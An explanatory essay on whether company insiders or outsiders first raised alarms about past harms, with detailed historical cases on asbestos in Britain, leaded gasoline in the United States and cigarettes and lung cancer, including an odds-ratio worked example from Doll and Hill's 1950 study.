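# Who First Raised Alarms About Past Technological Harms, Insiders or Outsiders

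## How to tell who raised an alarm first

Some products turn out to be harmful only after millions of people have used them. Well-documented cases include leaded gasoline, cigarettes, the painkiller Vioxx and CFCs, a group of gases used in refrigeration and spray cans. Critics say the same of social media. In each case, somebody noticed or foresaw the harm before companies or governments did much about it. That person could be an employee of the manufacturer, a university scientist, a government inspector or someone the product had hurt.

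Who raised the alarm first matters for deciding where to look for the next warning. If employees usually learn of a harm first, a society can rely heavily on staff reports, as long as it protects the people who make them and someone with authority reads them. If outsiders usually learn of it first, even a good reporting system inside the company will miss much of the danger, and society depends more on independent research, inspection and access to company data. The question is practical for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their staff work with new systems before the public can.

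Historians studying the same product can disagree about who raised the alarm first, because some look for the first person who knew about the harm and others for the first who spoke about it. Comparing cases therefore requires fixed definitions.

### Insiders, outsiders and hard cases

An insider is someone who learned of the harm through work for the company that made the product, as an employee, a contractor or a paid researcher. Everyone else is an outsider, including independent academics and doctors, regulators, journalists and affected publics. Affected publics are people exposed to the harm and those close to them, such as patients, neighbours and parents. The main comparison is between employees, academics, regulators and affected publics.

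Academics who depend on a company for money or data are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders, and the classification depends on how they learned of the harm. In 1953 Turner Brothers Asbestos, a manufacturer in Rochdale, in northern England, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that those with 20 or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. He published the result in 1955 although the company's directors tried to suppress it, as Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* (2001). Doll counts as an insider for that finding because he made it through work for the company, even though he was not an employee and his findings reached the medical press. The American doctor Irving Selikoff was an outsider throughout. He found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one plant, but the company would not let him see its records.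 He used trade union records instead, and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 339 of 392 workers with long exposure.

Production workers are both affected people and employees, because they breathe or handle the product and also learn about it on the job. A worker who falls ill and tells a doctor speaks mainly as an affected person, while one who has read the company's test results speaks as an employee.

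A regulator's scientist may disagree with the agency. The scientist still counts among the regulators, but the warning is dated to when the scientist gave it, and the agency gets a separate date for when it warns or acts. Officials can wait a long time for their agency to do either. The historian Bartrip (1998) notes in *Too little, too late* that Thomas Legge, a medical inspector of factories in Britain, resigned in protest because the government would not ban lead paint although substitutes existed.

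### Four dates and three degrees of knowledge

Accounts of a harm often merge four events:

- first knowledge inside the company, when someone working for it has evidence of the harm;
- the first private warning, which goes only to the company or a government office and which the public cannot read at the time;
- the first public warning, which anyone can read or hear;
- the first binding action, meaning a rule, required label, ban, court order or withdrawal that changes how people sell or use the product.

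The first alarm is the earliest documented warning, private or public, that names both the product and the harm. The lag is normally the time from that alarm to the first binding action. The events need not happen in the order listed. For example, a company may learn of a harm from a newspaper, or know of it for years while nobody warns anyone.

People can also know about a harm to different degrees, by predicting, observing or proving it, and different people often do each. Someone can predict a harm from chemistry or engineering before anyone has suffered it, or observe it in sick workers or an odd trial result. Proving it takes evidence strong enough to rule out the other likely explanations, usually from comparing exposed people with unexposed people, or long exposure with short. The inspector who sees sick workers has the earlier date, but the epidemiologist who counts them may be the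 one who persuades a government.

### The "Late lessons" project

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards and dates the first signals of harm from radiation to 1896, from asbestos to 1898 and from CFCs to 1974. A second volume in 2013 brought the total to 34 case studies, according to slides for a Collaborative on Health and the Environment briefing on the project, also titled *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013).

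For the first volume, the agency asked each case author the same four questions: when the first credible scientific early warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons follow. The second volume's authors worked from seven questions, and outside experts reviewed their chapters.

The European Environment Agency wanted its authors to judge each case by "the spirit of the times" and without hindsight. This was hard because many of them had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The agency told readers about this involvement. The 2001 volume also covers only hazards that proved real, so readers can't use it to tell how many false alarms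 people raised in the same years.

The project's model of a warning acted on in time is John Snow's, during the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Snow, a physician, had argued in an 1849 pamphlet that contaminated water spread the disease. When cholera broke out around Golden Square, he found that almost all of the first 83 people to die there had drawn water from one pump in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended that the authorities disable the pump, and they removed its handle the next day. Snow had good evidence of the cause 30 years before anyone understood the mechanism. Most relevant experts still believed that cholera travelled through the air, and Robert Koch announced the discovery of the responsible microbe only in 1884.

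The amount of evidence people need depends on what they want to do with it. The briefing slides quote the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who in 1965 thought "relatively slight evidence" was enough to ban a pill given to pregnant women, "fair evidence" was enough to cut exposure to a probable carcinogen at work, and "very strong evidence" was needed before restricting what the public smokes or eats. A harm can therefore count as established for one purpose years before it does for another.

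### Asbestos in Britain

Asbestos is a group of fibrous, fire-resistant minerals that mills can spin into yarn. Its dust causes asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879.

The earliest known British warning about asbestos came from the women who inspected factories for the Home Office. Their report for 1898 listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an easily demonstrated danger to health, and mentioned cases in which doctors had blamed the work for injured lungs. One inspector, Lucy Deane, wrote that a medical inspector had found sharp, glass-like particles under the microscope, and that where these hung in the air of a room, "the effects have been found to be injurious, as might have been expected". She was reporting harm that the shape of the dust had led her to expect, but her evidence fell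 well short of proof because nobody had counted the sick or compared them with other workers. Gee and Greenberg also credit Deane with the passage on the four trades, while Bartrip credits her chief, Adelaide Anderson. Both women worked for the regulator, so they were outsiders.

The report covers 1898, but the public could not read it until later. In February 1899 the Home Secretary told the House of Commons that the full factory report should appear towards the end of that year, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. In July the MP Charles Dilke complained, in the debate printed under Hansard's *Class II*, that members still lacked the chief woman inspector's part, although it was surely ready. The warning was therefore made privately in 1898 or early 1899 and became public in the second half of 1899 at the earliest.

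Some workers had probably noticed before the inspectors did. In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for some fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb the fibres. The man said that ten people had been working in that room when he joined it and that the other nine were dead. If he was right, workers there had seen the harm as it happened, but nobody wrote down what they said to one another, so we can't tell when they first noticed it. Murray reported the man's account to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906. He added that factories were now said to take more care over dust, which made the disease less likely. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes, and no one checked the patient's claim.

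The date when people inside the companies first knew of the harm is the hardest of the four to establish. In 1906 Anderson praised the exhaust ventilation at a very large asbestos works in Lancashire, so its managers already thought the dust worth removing, for whatever reason. Firmer evidence dates from 1922, when a Rochdale doctor diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" in Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in Turner Brothers' spinning room. Bartrip cites the diagnosis from the archive of Turner & Newall, the firm's parent company, but this does not show when managers first read it.

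After Kershaw died in 1924, the pathologist William Cooke told the inquest that asbestos particles had scarred her lungs and killed her, and he published the case in the *British Medical Journal*. In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer of health told the Factory Department about another asbestos worker with scarred lungs, and the department opened an inquiry the next month. The inquiry led to Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930). Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, studied 363 workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. The rate was 66% among those with 20 years or more in the trade and zero among those with less than four. Such a steep rise with length of service is hard to explain by anything except the work. The survey missed people who had already left through illness, so the true rate was probably higher.

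Binding action followed quickly. The Asbestos Industry Regulations, dated 31 December 1931, required factories to control dust from 1 March 1932. They did not cover many people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers, and the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985, according to Kazan-Allen's *Asbestos Finally Banned in the United Kingdom*. *The Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999* extended the ban to white asbestos on 24 November of that year.

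The first binding rules came about 33 years after the 1898 report and less than eight years after Cooke's 1924 paper. The final ban came a century after the 1898 report. Whichever dates are used to measure the lag, the first documented warning came from a regulator's staff, a hospital doctor or a pathologist, not from a company employee.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Hindsight can make an early warning seem more prominent than it was. Bartrip argues that historians have combined a few scattered remarks into an alarm that nobody at the time could have noticed. Anderson's comments on asbestos in the 1899 report filled fewer than six lines out of 536 pages. An 891-page book on dangerous trades, published in 1902, mentioned asbestos once. The industry was also small, with 3,762 workers in the 1921 census, and doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis. In Bartrip's view, officials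 acted quickly once they had real evidence, and Legge, by then an adviser to the trade unions, praised them for it in 1931.

Greenberg, whose earlier work Bartrip had criticized, and Gee reply in effect that officials could have investigated through long-term surveys of workers' health in the years after 1898. Deane herself had named the missing evidence, reliable comparative mortality statistics, but she called it "practically unattainable" for any single factory with the time her office had. Her remark supports both sides, because she knew what would settle the question but lacked the means to get it. The 1898 report is good evidence of who noticed first, but weaker evidence that officials of the day ignored something obvious.

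Litigation distorts the record of what insiders knew. Outsiders mostly publish their warnings, which survive in libraries, but company papers tend to stay closed unless someone sues the company or leaks them. Historians can read what Turner Brothers' doctor told his managers about Canadian asbestos mines in 1952 because an American bank, Chase Manhattan, later sued Turner & Newall and copied its files onto microfilm. Two cases against Cape, another British asbestos company, were settled after the trial but before judgment, and the documents were due to be destroyed when a victims' group asked for copies, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that courts should normally grant access to documents that a judge has received and a party has referred to at trial, according to New Law Journal's *Victory for open justice*. A company that nobody has sued may therefore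 look ignorant only because its files are closed, and a count of first alarms will tend to miss insiders in industries with few lawsuits.

One product can also cause several harms, each with its own first observer. Asbestos did so three times over.

| Harm | Early documented signal | Observer | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Factory report for 1898 | Regulator's inspectors | Merewether and Price's survey, 1930 |
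| Lung cancer | Three cases described to the Trades Union Congress, 1932 | Freelance investigator | Doll's study of Rochdale workers, 1955 |
| Mesothelioma | Unusual cluster near South African mines, 1955 | Local doctor | Asbestos exposure traced in 45 of 47 cases, 1960 |

Doll, the insider in the table, supplied the strong evidence on lung cancer, but not the first sign of it. Before he published, some industry insiders also had two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Mesothelioma was different because many of its victims had never worked with asbestos. The South African cases included people who had played on waste dumps as children. Researchers in London studied 76 cases, and over half were people who had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of Cape's factory. A company doctor who examined only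 employees would not have seen these neighbours.

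## Leaded gasoline and the scientists who warned its makers

Scientists warned about leaded gasoline in letters written in 1922, before filling stations began selling it in February 1923. Within months, the lead additive poisoned workers who made it. Lead dust from car exhausts harmed the public more slowly, and researchers needed about half a century to prove the harm.

### Why General Motors chose lead

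A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Higher compression gets more power from each gallon, but it can make part of the mixture explode before the flame arrives, which engineers call knock. In 1916 the inventor Charles Kettering and his colleagues began looking for a fuel additive to prevent knock, and General Motors (GM) bought their laboratory in 1919. Kettering then ran GM's research, and Thomas Midgley, who later helped invent CFCs, led the work on fuels. On 9 December 1921 Midgley's team tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead that mixes with gasoline, and the knock in their test engine stopped. *Ethyl* (Kovarik 2005), a history of the product, gives the dose as two to four grams per gallon and the cost as about a penny.

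GM knew of other ways to prevent knock. Ethyl alcohol worked if it made up 10–20% of the fuel. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the second *Late lessons* volume, that Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis in October 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol. He praised alcohol as clean and powerful, but said making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Prohibition also made alcohol hard to obtain, even for experiments.

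Lead was cheap, worked in tiny amounts and was expected to bring large profits. In March 1923 Midgley advised Kettering to count on at least 20% of American gasoline sales at three cents gross per gallon, or about $36 million a year.

### The warnings of 1922

The earliest warning with an exact date came from the chemist William Mansfield Clark, who wrote to a colleague in the US Public Health Service on 11 October 1922 that leaded gasoline would be a "serious menace to the public health". He thought lead oxide dust would probably stay close to the ground on busy streets. Nobody had yet fallen ill from exhaust, so Clark was predicting the harm from what he knew of the chemistry.

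The first dated alarm came from a government scientist, Clark, although his agency had no power to regulate industrial chemicals. From 1920 he was chief of chemistry at the Hygienic Laboratory, part of the Public Health Service. The staff list in McCoy and Bengtson (1920), in *Hygienic Laboratory—Bulletin No. 122*, gives him that post, and NIH's *Clark, William Mansfield (1884-1964)* dates his time there to 1920–1927. Needleman and Gee call him a professor, which would make him an academic outside government, but he became one only in 1927, at Johns Hopkins University, according to Vickery (1967), in *William Mansfield Clark*.

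Clark's warning took ten weeks to reach the company. It passed through several officials before Surgeon General Hugh Cumming wrote to GM's chairman, Pierre du Pont, on 20 December. Cumming asked whether the company had considered the public's health, since small daily doses of lead build up in the body. Midgley answered ten days later that GM had given the matter "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still felt sure the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

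Academics had also written to Midgley or Kettering about the danger, including Robert Wilson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reid Hunt of Harvard and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson. So had a chemist in Germany, who called tetraethyl lead "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. Kovarik identifies him as Charles Kraus of Potsdam, but the chemist of that name was an American. The writer was more likely Erich Krause, a Berlin specialist in organic lead compounds. The dates of these letters are uncertain, so one of the academics may have written before Clark did.

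The scientists who warned the makers were all outsiders. Henderson had a contract with Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later joined GM in selling the lead additive, but he heard about GM's work from Hunt. The warnings were also private. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, public archives held almost no original documents on the dispute until 1991, when the General Motors Institute released Midgley's files.

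Those files show that people inside GM had already seen the concentrated liquid cause lead poisoning. In December 1922 Midgley told a chemist at Cornell University that some of the chemist's men might get painter's colic, the stomach pain that lead causes. He wrote that it was "nothing to worry about" because several of his own staff had it. Midgley himself spent part of that winter in Florida recovering from lead poisoning. From there he told an oil engineer that the fuel would almost certainly not poison the public, and that he feared laws inspired by "fanatical health cranks".

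### Deaths at Dayton, Deepwater and Bayway

GM made the additive at a small plant in Dayton, Ohio, and the chemical company DuPont made it at a much larger one in Deepwater, New Jersey. Standard Oil opened a trial unit at its Bayway refinery, near New York City, in September 1924. Workers had to open the reaction vessels between stages, which released lead vapour. They recovered parts of the machinery by pressing half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots.

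Frank Durr was the first to die at Deepwater, in September 1923. Two men died at Dayton in April 1924, and more died at Deepwater that summer and autumn. Kovarik finds that nobody outside the companies understood how these deaths were connected. *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers*, a newspaper report that survives as an anonymous repost, suggests one reason. It quotes the editor of the local paper near Deepwater as saying that the company suppressed news about the lead plant and that he relied on workmen for what he printed.

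Managers had much more information. In June 1924 GM's president, Alfred Sloan, approved a medical committee under W. G. Thompson, a consulting physician to Standard Oil. *A new industrial poison*, a paper apparently by Thompson, notes that chemists had long known the concentrated compound to be extremely toxic. The committee's report that August was highly cautionary. Irénée du Pont, who ran DuPont, told Sloan that he was "not disturbed by the severity of the findings". He thought that nitroglycerin was more dangerous to make and that worn paint would shed far more lead than car exhausts. In September DuPont engineers visited Bayway and found its safety precautions "grossly inadequate". These insiders saw the danger a month before the worst accident, but the public did not hear from them.

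In late October 1924 workers at Bayway began to hallucinate. Some snatched at imaginary insects, and several became so violent that they had to be put in straitjackets. Five men died within about a week. Workers had already nicknamed the additive "loony gas" and the Deepwater plant the "house of butterflies", so they had recognised the danger themselves.

The warning became public because a county medical examiner called the district attorney after the first Bayway worker died in hospital. The district attorney began an investigation, reporters noticed, and the story reached front pages on 27 October. Standard Oil made no official comment at first. Henderson told the newspapers that the mystery gas was tetraethyl lead and that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by. That prediction was wrong, because exhaust harmed people through small doses over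 years.

Midgley met the press on 30 October. He poured the liquid over his hands, sniffed it for a minute and said workers had been injured because they ignored instructions. When reporters pressed him, he admitted the two deaths at Dayton. Counts of the dead differ. An internal DuPont history from 1936 lists 16 plant workers and one related suicide, while Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline about two years after Clark's memo. These bans were the first binding action, but they did not last.

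### The Bureau of Mines study

When the Bayway workers died, the US Bureau of Mines was already testing leaded exhaust on animals in a safety study funded by GM. A. C. Fieldner, a chemist at the bureau, had advised against the work in June 1923, partly because any result might damage relations with the oil or motor industry, but the bureau accepted it that September.

Kettering made the bureau agree to issue no progress reports. Its staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in official letters, so that a leak would cause less alarm. In June 1924 a contract gave GM, which already controlled the funding, control over publication too, through the right to see manuscripts for "comment, criticism and approval".

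The researchers exposed animals to the exhaust of a small engine that GM had supplied. Five puppies were born in the test chamber and returned to it each day with their mother, apparently without harm. On 31 October 1924, the day after Midgley's press conference, the bureau announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote".

Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate. The experiment therefore left out the hazard Clark had described. Other critics, including David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, thought the study was too small and too short. Companies with rival products also took an interest. Deppe Motors Corporation (1924), a New York firm that sold its own type of engine, sent the bureau's director a newspaper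 report about tetraethyl lead in a victim's brain.

The bureau had invited Henderson to join the study in 1924, but he refused because he wanted more freedom than it offered. Soon afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the bureau and another with Standard Oil. Needleman and Gee treat this as punishment for his views, though the timing alone does not prove it.

### The conference of May 1925

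Cumming invited industry and public health experts to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, and more than 100 people came. By then GM and Standard Oil were selling the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

The industry speakers argued that American progress depended on better fuel and that every innovation carried risks. They blamed the deaths on careless workers and said that drivers and pedestrians were exposed only to very dilute lead. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save petroleum. The argument was serious in 1925, when the US Geological Survey and others expected oil to run short within decades.

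Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department said that the public had used leaded gasoline for 27 months, long enough for any poisonings to appear. Few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation paid him as a consultant. A week earlier, he had privately told the Public Health Service that he shared some of its scientists' concerns but feared that such restrictions would stop progress.

The lack of obvious harm early on was weak evidence that leaded gasoline was safe. In a speech in April 1925, a month before the conference, Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). At the conference he said that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably miss a mild case in someone who had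 inhaled the lead.

Hamilton argued that no regulation could make the fuel safe. A factory owner might control conditions indoors, she said, "but how can you control the whole country?" She also urged the industry to find another additive. Midgley had told chemists in April that no other known material would work, although he had promoted alcohol himself less than four years earlier. Cumming had planned to spend two or three days on alternatives, but the conference ended after one day.

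The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while six medical experts reviewed the evidence. They had about seven months, and the study they relied on covered only 252 people, including garage workers and drivers. It found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. To estimate exposure in the street, the experts used a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik objects that lead could build up like this only while an engine was fairly new. Lead concentrations later measured in cities were far higher than the experts had estimated.

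In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided the fuel was properly regulated. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service recommended a limit on the lead in each gallon, Ethyl accepted it voluntarily, and sales resumed. The Service never carried out the long-term research.

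### Kehoe's rule

Industry paid for nearly all research on leaded gasoline over the next 40 years. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. Ethyl, DuPont and GM gave $130,000 to set up the laboratory he ran. At the 1925 conference he had defended the fuel by arguing that nobody had evidence it harmed the public. The principle behind this, here called Kehoe's rule, was that critics had to show harm before anyone restricted the product. Henderson and Edsall wanted the makers to show first that it was safe.

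Ethyl employed Kehoe, who did most of the research into whether leaded gasoline was harmful, and other researchers had little money to check his results. His rule might have worked if independent scientists had been looking for harm. As an insider, he had unusually good access to data, and he used it to defend the product. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop calling leaded gasoline dangerous.

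Kehoe held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain level, and that the public's exposure was far below that level. He first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant. Both groups excreted lead, so he concluded that some lead was normal. His critics replied that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes. Kehoe then looked for unexposed people in a remote farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers, but their food and utensils contained it as well, so they were also a poor comparison group because they had been exposed.

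He also had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. From this work he set the danger level at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. These remained the standards for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980. They marked the levels at which doctors could see symptoms, so doctors could not use them to detect damage that had no obvious signs.

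### How Patterson and Needleman found the harm

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead contamination while measuring the age of the earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two metals in a meteorite show how old it is. Patterson's samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair. He built an extremely clean laboratory to keep it out, and then realised that earlier researchers had mistaken this contamination for the natural level of lead.

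In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead, and wrote that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe had inferred that lead in the body was natural because everyone had it, but Patterson showed that it came from pollution that had spread everywhere. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, cite an estimate that blood contained 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre before the industrial age, one five-thousandth of the level Kehoe considered dangerous for adults.

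Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and called him "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing the paper so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and oil industry members of his university's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. He used money from other sources to study Arctic ice, and found far more lead in recent layers than in layers from before the industrial revolution.

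Patterson had shown that people carried an unnatural amount of lead, but not that it was making them ill. The paediatrician Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the *Late lessons* chapter, looked for damage in children with no symptoms. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected baby teeth, which store lead for years. In 1979 they compared 58 children with high tooth lead to 100 with low tooth lead. The high-lead children scored about four points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the lead results rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, and the more lead children had in their teeth, the more problems the teachers reported.

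One study of this kind cannot rule out every other cause, such as differences between families, although the team checked for 39 of them. But the study did show how Kehoe's standards could miss harm, because a child could do worse at school without ever looking ill to a doctor.

### Removing the lead

The first lasting national limit came before Needleman's study. Congress had strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had clear authority to act. The agency decided the law let it protect the public without irrefutable proof of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe how they drafted the regulation as young EPA employees.

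In February 1972 the EPA made its first proposal, which was meant to keep lead in the air below two micrograms per cubic metre. Industry replied that people got very little of their lead from air. Many public health scientists were sceptical too, because old paint caused the worst poisonings in children and the scientists feared losing funding to address it. The EPA then gathered evidence that traffic left lead in roadside dirt and dust, which children swallowed, and made a new proposal in January 1973. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and that October a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide.

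The EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973, 51 years after Clark's memo. The rule was designed to cut lead emissions from cars to 60–65% below their 1971 level by 1980. Legal challenges continued until 1976.

Besides harming health, lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases, which most new cars had from 1975. A separate EPA rule therefore required almost lead-free gasoline for these cars. That rule alone would have reduced lead more slowly, as people replaced their old cars. The health rule also covered the fuel for cars already on the road.

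Leaded gasoline stayed on sale for older vehicles. Minnesota's legislature wanted to ban it in the 1980s, but federal law did not allow states to do so, so the legislature petitioned Congress. Mielke, who had mapped lead in Baltimore's soil, testified for the state in June 1984. The EPA sharply cut the permitted amount of lead in gasoline from January 1986, and a federal ban for road vehicles took full effect in 1996.

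Nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s, but under 5% did in the early 1990s, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022). Limits on lead in paint and plumbing helped, but average blood lead closely followed the amount of lead in gasoline from year to year. Cars worldwide had emitted more than nine million tonnes of lead by the time other countries finished removing lead from gasoline, Chen and colleagues report. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, in 2021. Some small aircraft still use it.

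## Cigarettes, cancer and nicotine

Hospital doctors and statisticians found the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and scientists inside the tobacco companies privately accepted it within a few years. People inside the companies recognized nicotine addiction about 25 years before official medicine did, although a few outside doctors had described it even earlier.

### Why one doctor could not see the cancer risk

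Doctors had registered only 140 cases of lung cancer worldwide in 1889, according to *Polonium and Lung Cancer*. In England and Wales, yearly deaths from it rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, as Doll and Hill (1950) noted in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*. Many doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others blamed car exhaust, which men breathed more than women did, as *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts. The statistician Percy Stocks pointed out that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, so better diagnosis could not fully explain the increase.

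A few people suspected early on that tobacco could cause cancer. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that Herman Rothmann, a German medical student, blamed tobacco dust in 1898, and that the physician Isaac Adler named tobacco and alcohol as possible causes in a 1912 monograph. In 1939 the American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey reported a probable link based on several dozen of their own patients. *Lung Cancer*, a review of the disease, counts their report among the first reliable ones. None of the four had compared patients with similar people who did not have the disease.

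Smokers could not have worked out the risk from experience. The workers who made leaded gasoline fell ill within days or weeks, but lung cancer appeared 20 to 50 years after a person began to smoke, and most smokers never got it.

Doctors also had trouble seeing the link because nearly all their male patients smoked. In London hospitals in the late 1940s, about 96% of men without cancer were or had been smokers. Finding that 30 out of 30 men with lung cancer smoked would therefore have told a doctor very little, because 30 men with other illnesses would have included only about one non-smoker. Most doctors smoked as well. Doll later said that smoking was so common that it had "dulled the collective sense that tobacco might be a major threat to health" (quoted in Thun, *When truth is unwelcome*).

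### Four studies that compared patients

A case-control study can reveal a risk that no single doctor would notice. Researchers take people who have a disease, the cases, and similar people who do not, the controls, and ask both groups about their past. If the cases were exposed to something much more often than the controls, that exposure may have caused the disease. The method suits diseases that develop slowly, because researchers do not have to wait decades for people to fall ill. Its weakness is that it relies on people's memories and on a fair choice of controls.

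Franz Müller, a doctor in Cologne, published such a study in 1939. He sent a questionnaire to the relatives of 86 men who had died of lung cancer and compared the dead men's smoking habits with those of 86 healthy men of the same ages. Only three of the men with cancer had been non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger, of the University of Jena, compared 93 men who had died of lung cancer with 270 men from the city. They had written to 195 families and 700 living men, so fewer than half of those they asked were included in the results, and those who answered may have differed from those who did not.

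English-speaking researchers rarely cited either paper until much later, partly because of the war. Historians of medicine still disagree about how much credit Müller deserves. Alfredo Morabia calls it a myth that Müller's was the first important study of cigarettes and lung cancer. Stellman (2012), in *On Being First in Epidemiology*, contrasts the study's limited effect on public health with the effect of later work.

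In the United States, a medical student named Ernst Wynder watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer and later heard from the man's widow that he had smoked two packs a day. After this, Wynder began interviewing patients in 1948, although he had no training in statistics. He then persuaded Evarts Graham, a leading chest surgeon and a heavy smoker, to let him continue on Graham's wards and to introduce him to other surgeons. Their 1950 paper covered 684 confirmed cases. Editors at the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had been hesitating over a smaller study by Morton Levin and colleagues because they did not know the method. When Wynder's similar paper arrived with Graham's name on it, they printed both in the same issue.

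In Britain, the Medical Research Council, a public body that funds research, held an informal conference on lung cancer in February 1947, according to *Medicine and the Public*. The conference led to a study by Richard Doll, who would later count the asbestos deaths at Rochdale, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. Both men smoked, and they expected to find that road tar and exhaust fumes were to blame. Twenty London hospitals told them about new cancer patients. Hospital social workers interviewed each patient with lung cancer and another patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital.

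| Study | Men with lung cancer | Men compared with them | Non-smokers (cases / controls) | Heavy smokers (cases / controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller, 1939 | 86 | 86 | 3% / 16% | 65% / 36% |
| Schairer and Schöniger, 1943 | 93 | 270 | 3% / 16% | 31% / 9% |
| Wynder and Graham, 1950 | 605 | 882 | 1% / 15% | 51% / 19% |
| Doll and Hill, 1950 | 649 | 649 | 0.3% / 4% | 26% / 13% |

The studies defined heavy smoking differently, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows. For example, Wynder and Graham used more than 20 cigarettes a day, while Doll and Hill's figures are for 25 or more.

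### An odds ratio from the London study

Researchers usually summarise a case-control study with an odds ratio. Doll and Hill did not calculate one, but their figures for men are enough to do so:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 |

The men with lung cancer included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, a ratio of 323.5 to 1. The other men included 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so male smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as male non-smokers to develop lung cancer. The difference looks much smaller in percentages, since 99.7% of the men with lung cancer smoked and 95.8% of the other men did.

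The figure of 14 is imprecise because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers. If there had been a third, the ratio would have fallen to about nine. The same calculation for women gives about 2.5. Most women old enough to have lung cancer in 1950 had never smoked or had started only recently.

Doll and Hill found stronger evidence in how much people smoked. The proportion of men with cancer rose steadily from light smokers to heavy ones, which is hard to explain by chance or by a few mistaken answers. They estimated, on assumptions they called speculative, that people over 45 who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about 50 times the risk of non-smokers.

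They also tested their own work for bias. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, and might have unintentionally recorded more smoking for them. But 209 of these patients were later found not to have lung cancer, and their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. The interviewers' expectations therefore could not explain the result.

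Doll and Hill reported that the patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than the controls to say they inhaled, although smoke should do more harm if it reaches the lungs. They did not explain this result. Four later studies of men found that lung cancer was more common among smokers who inhaled.
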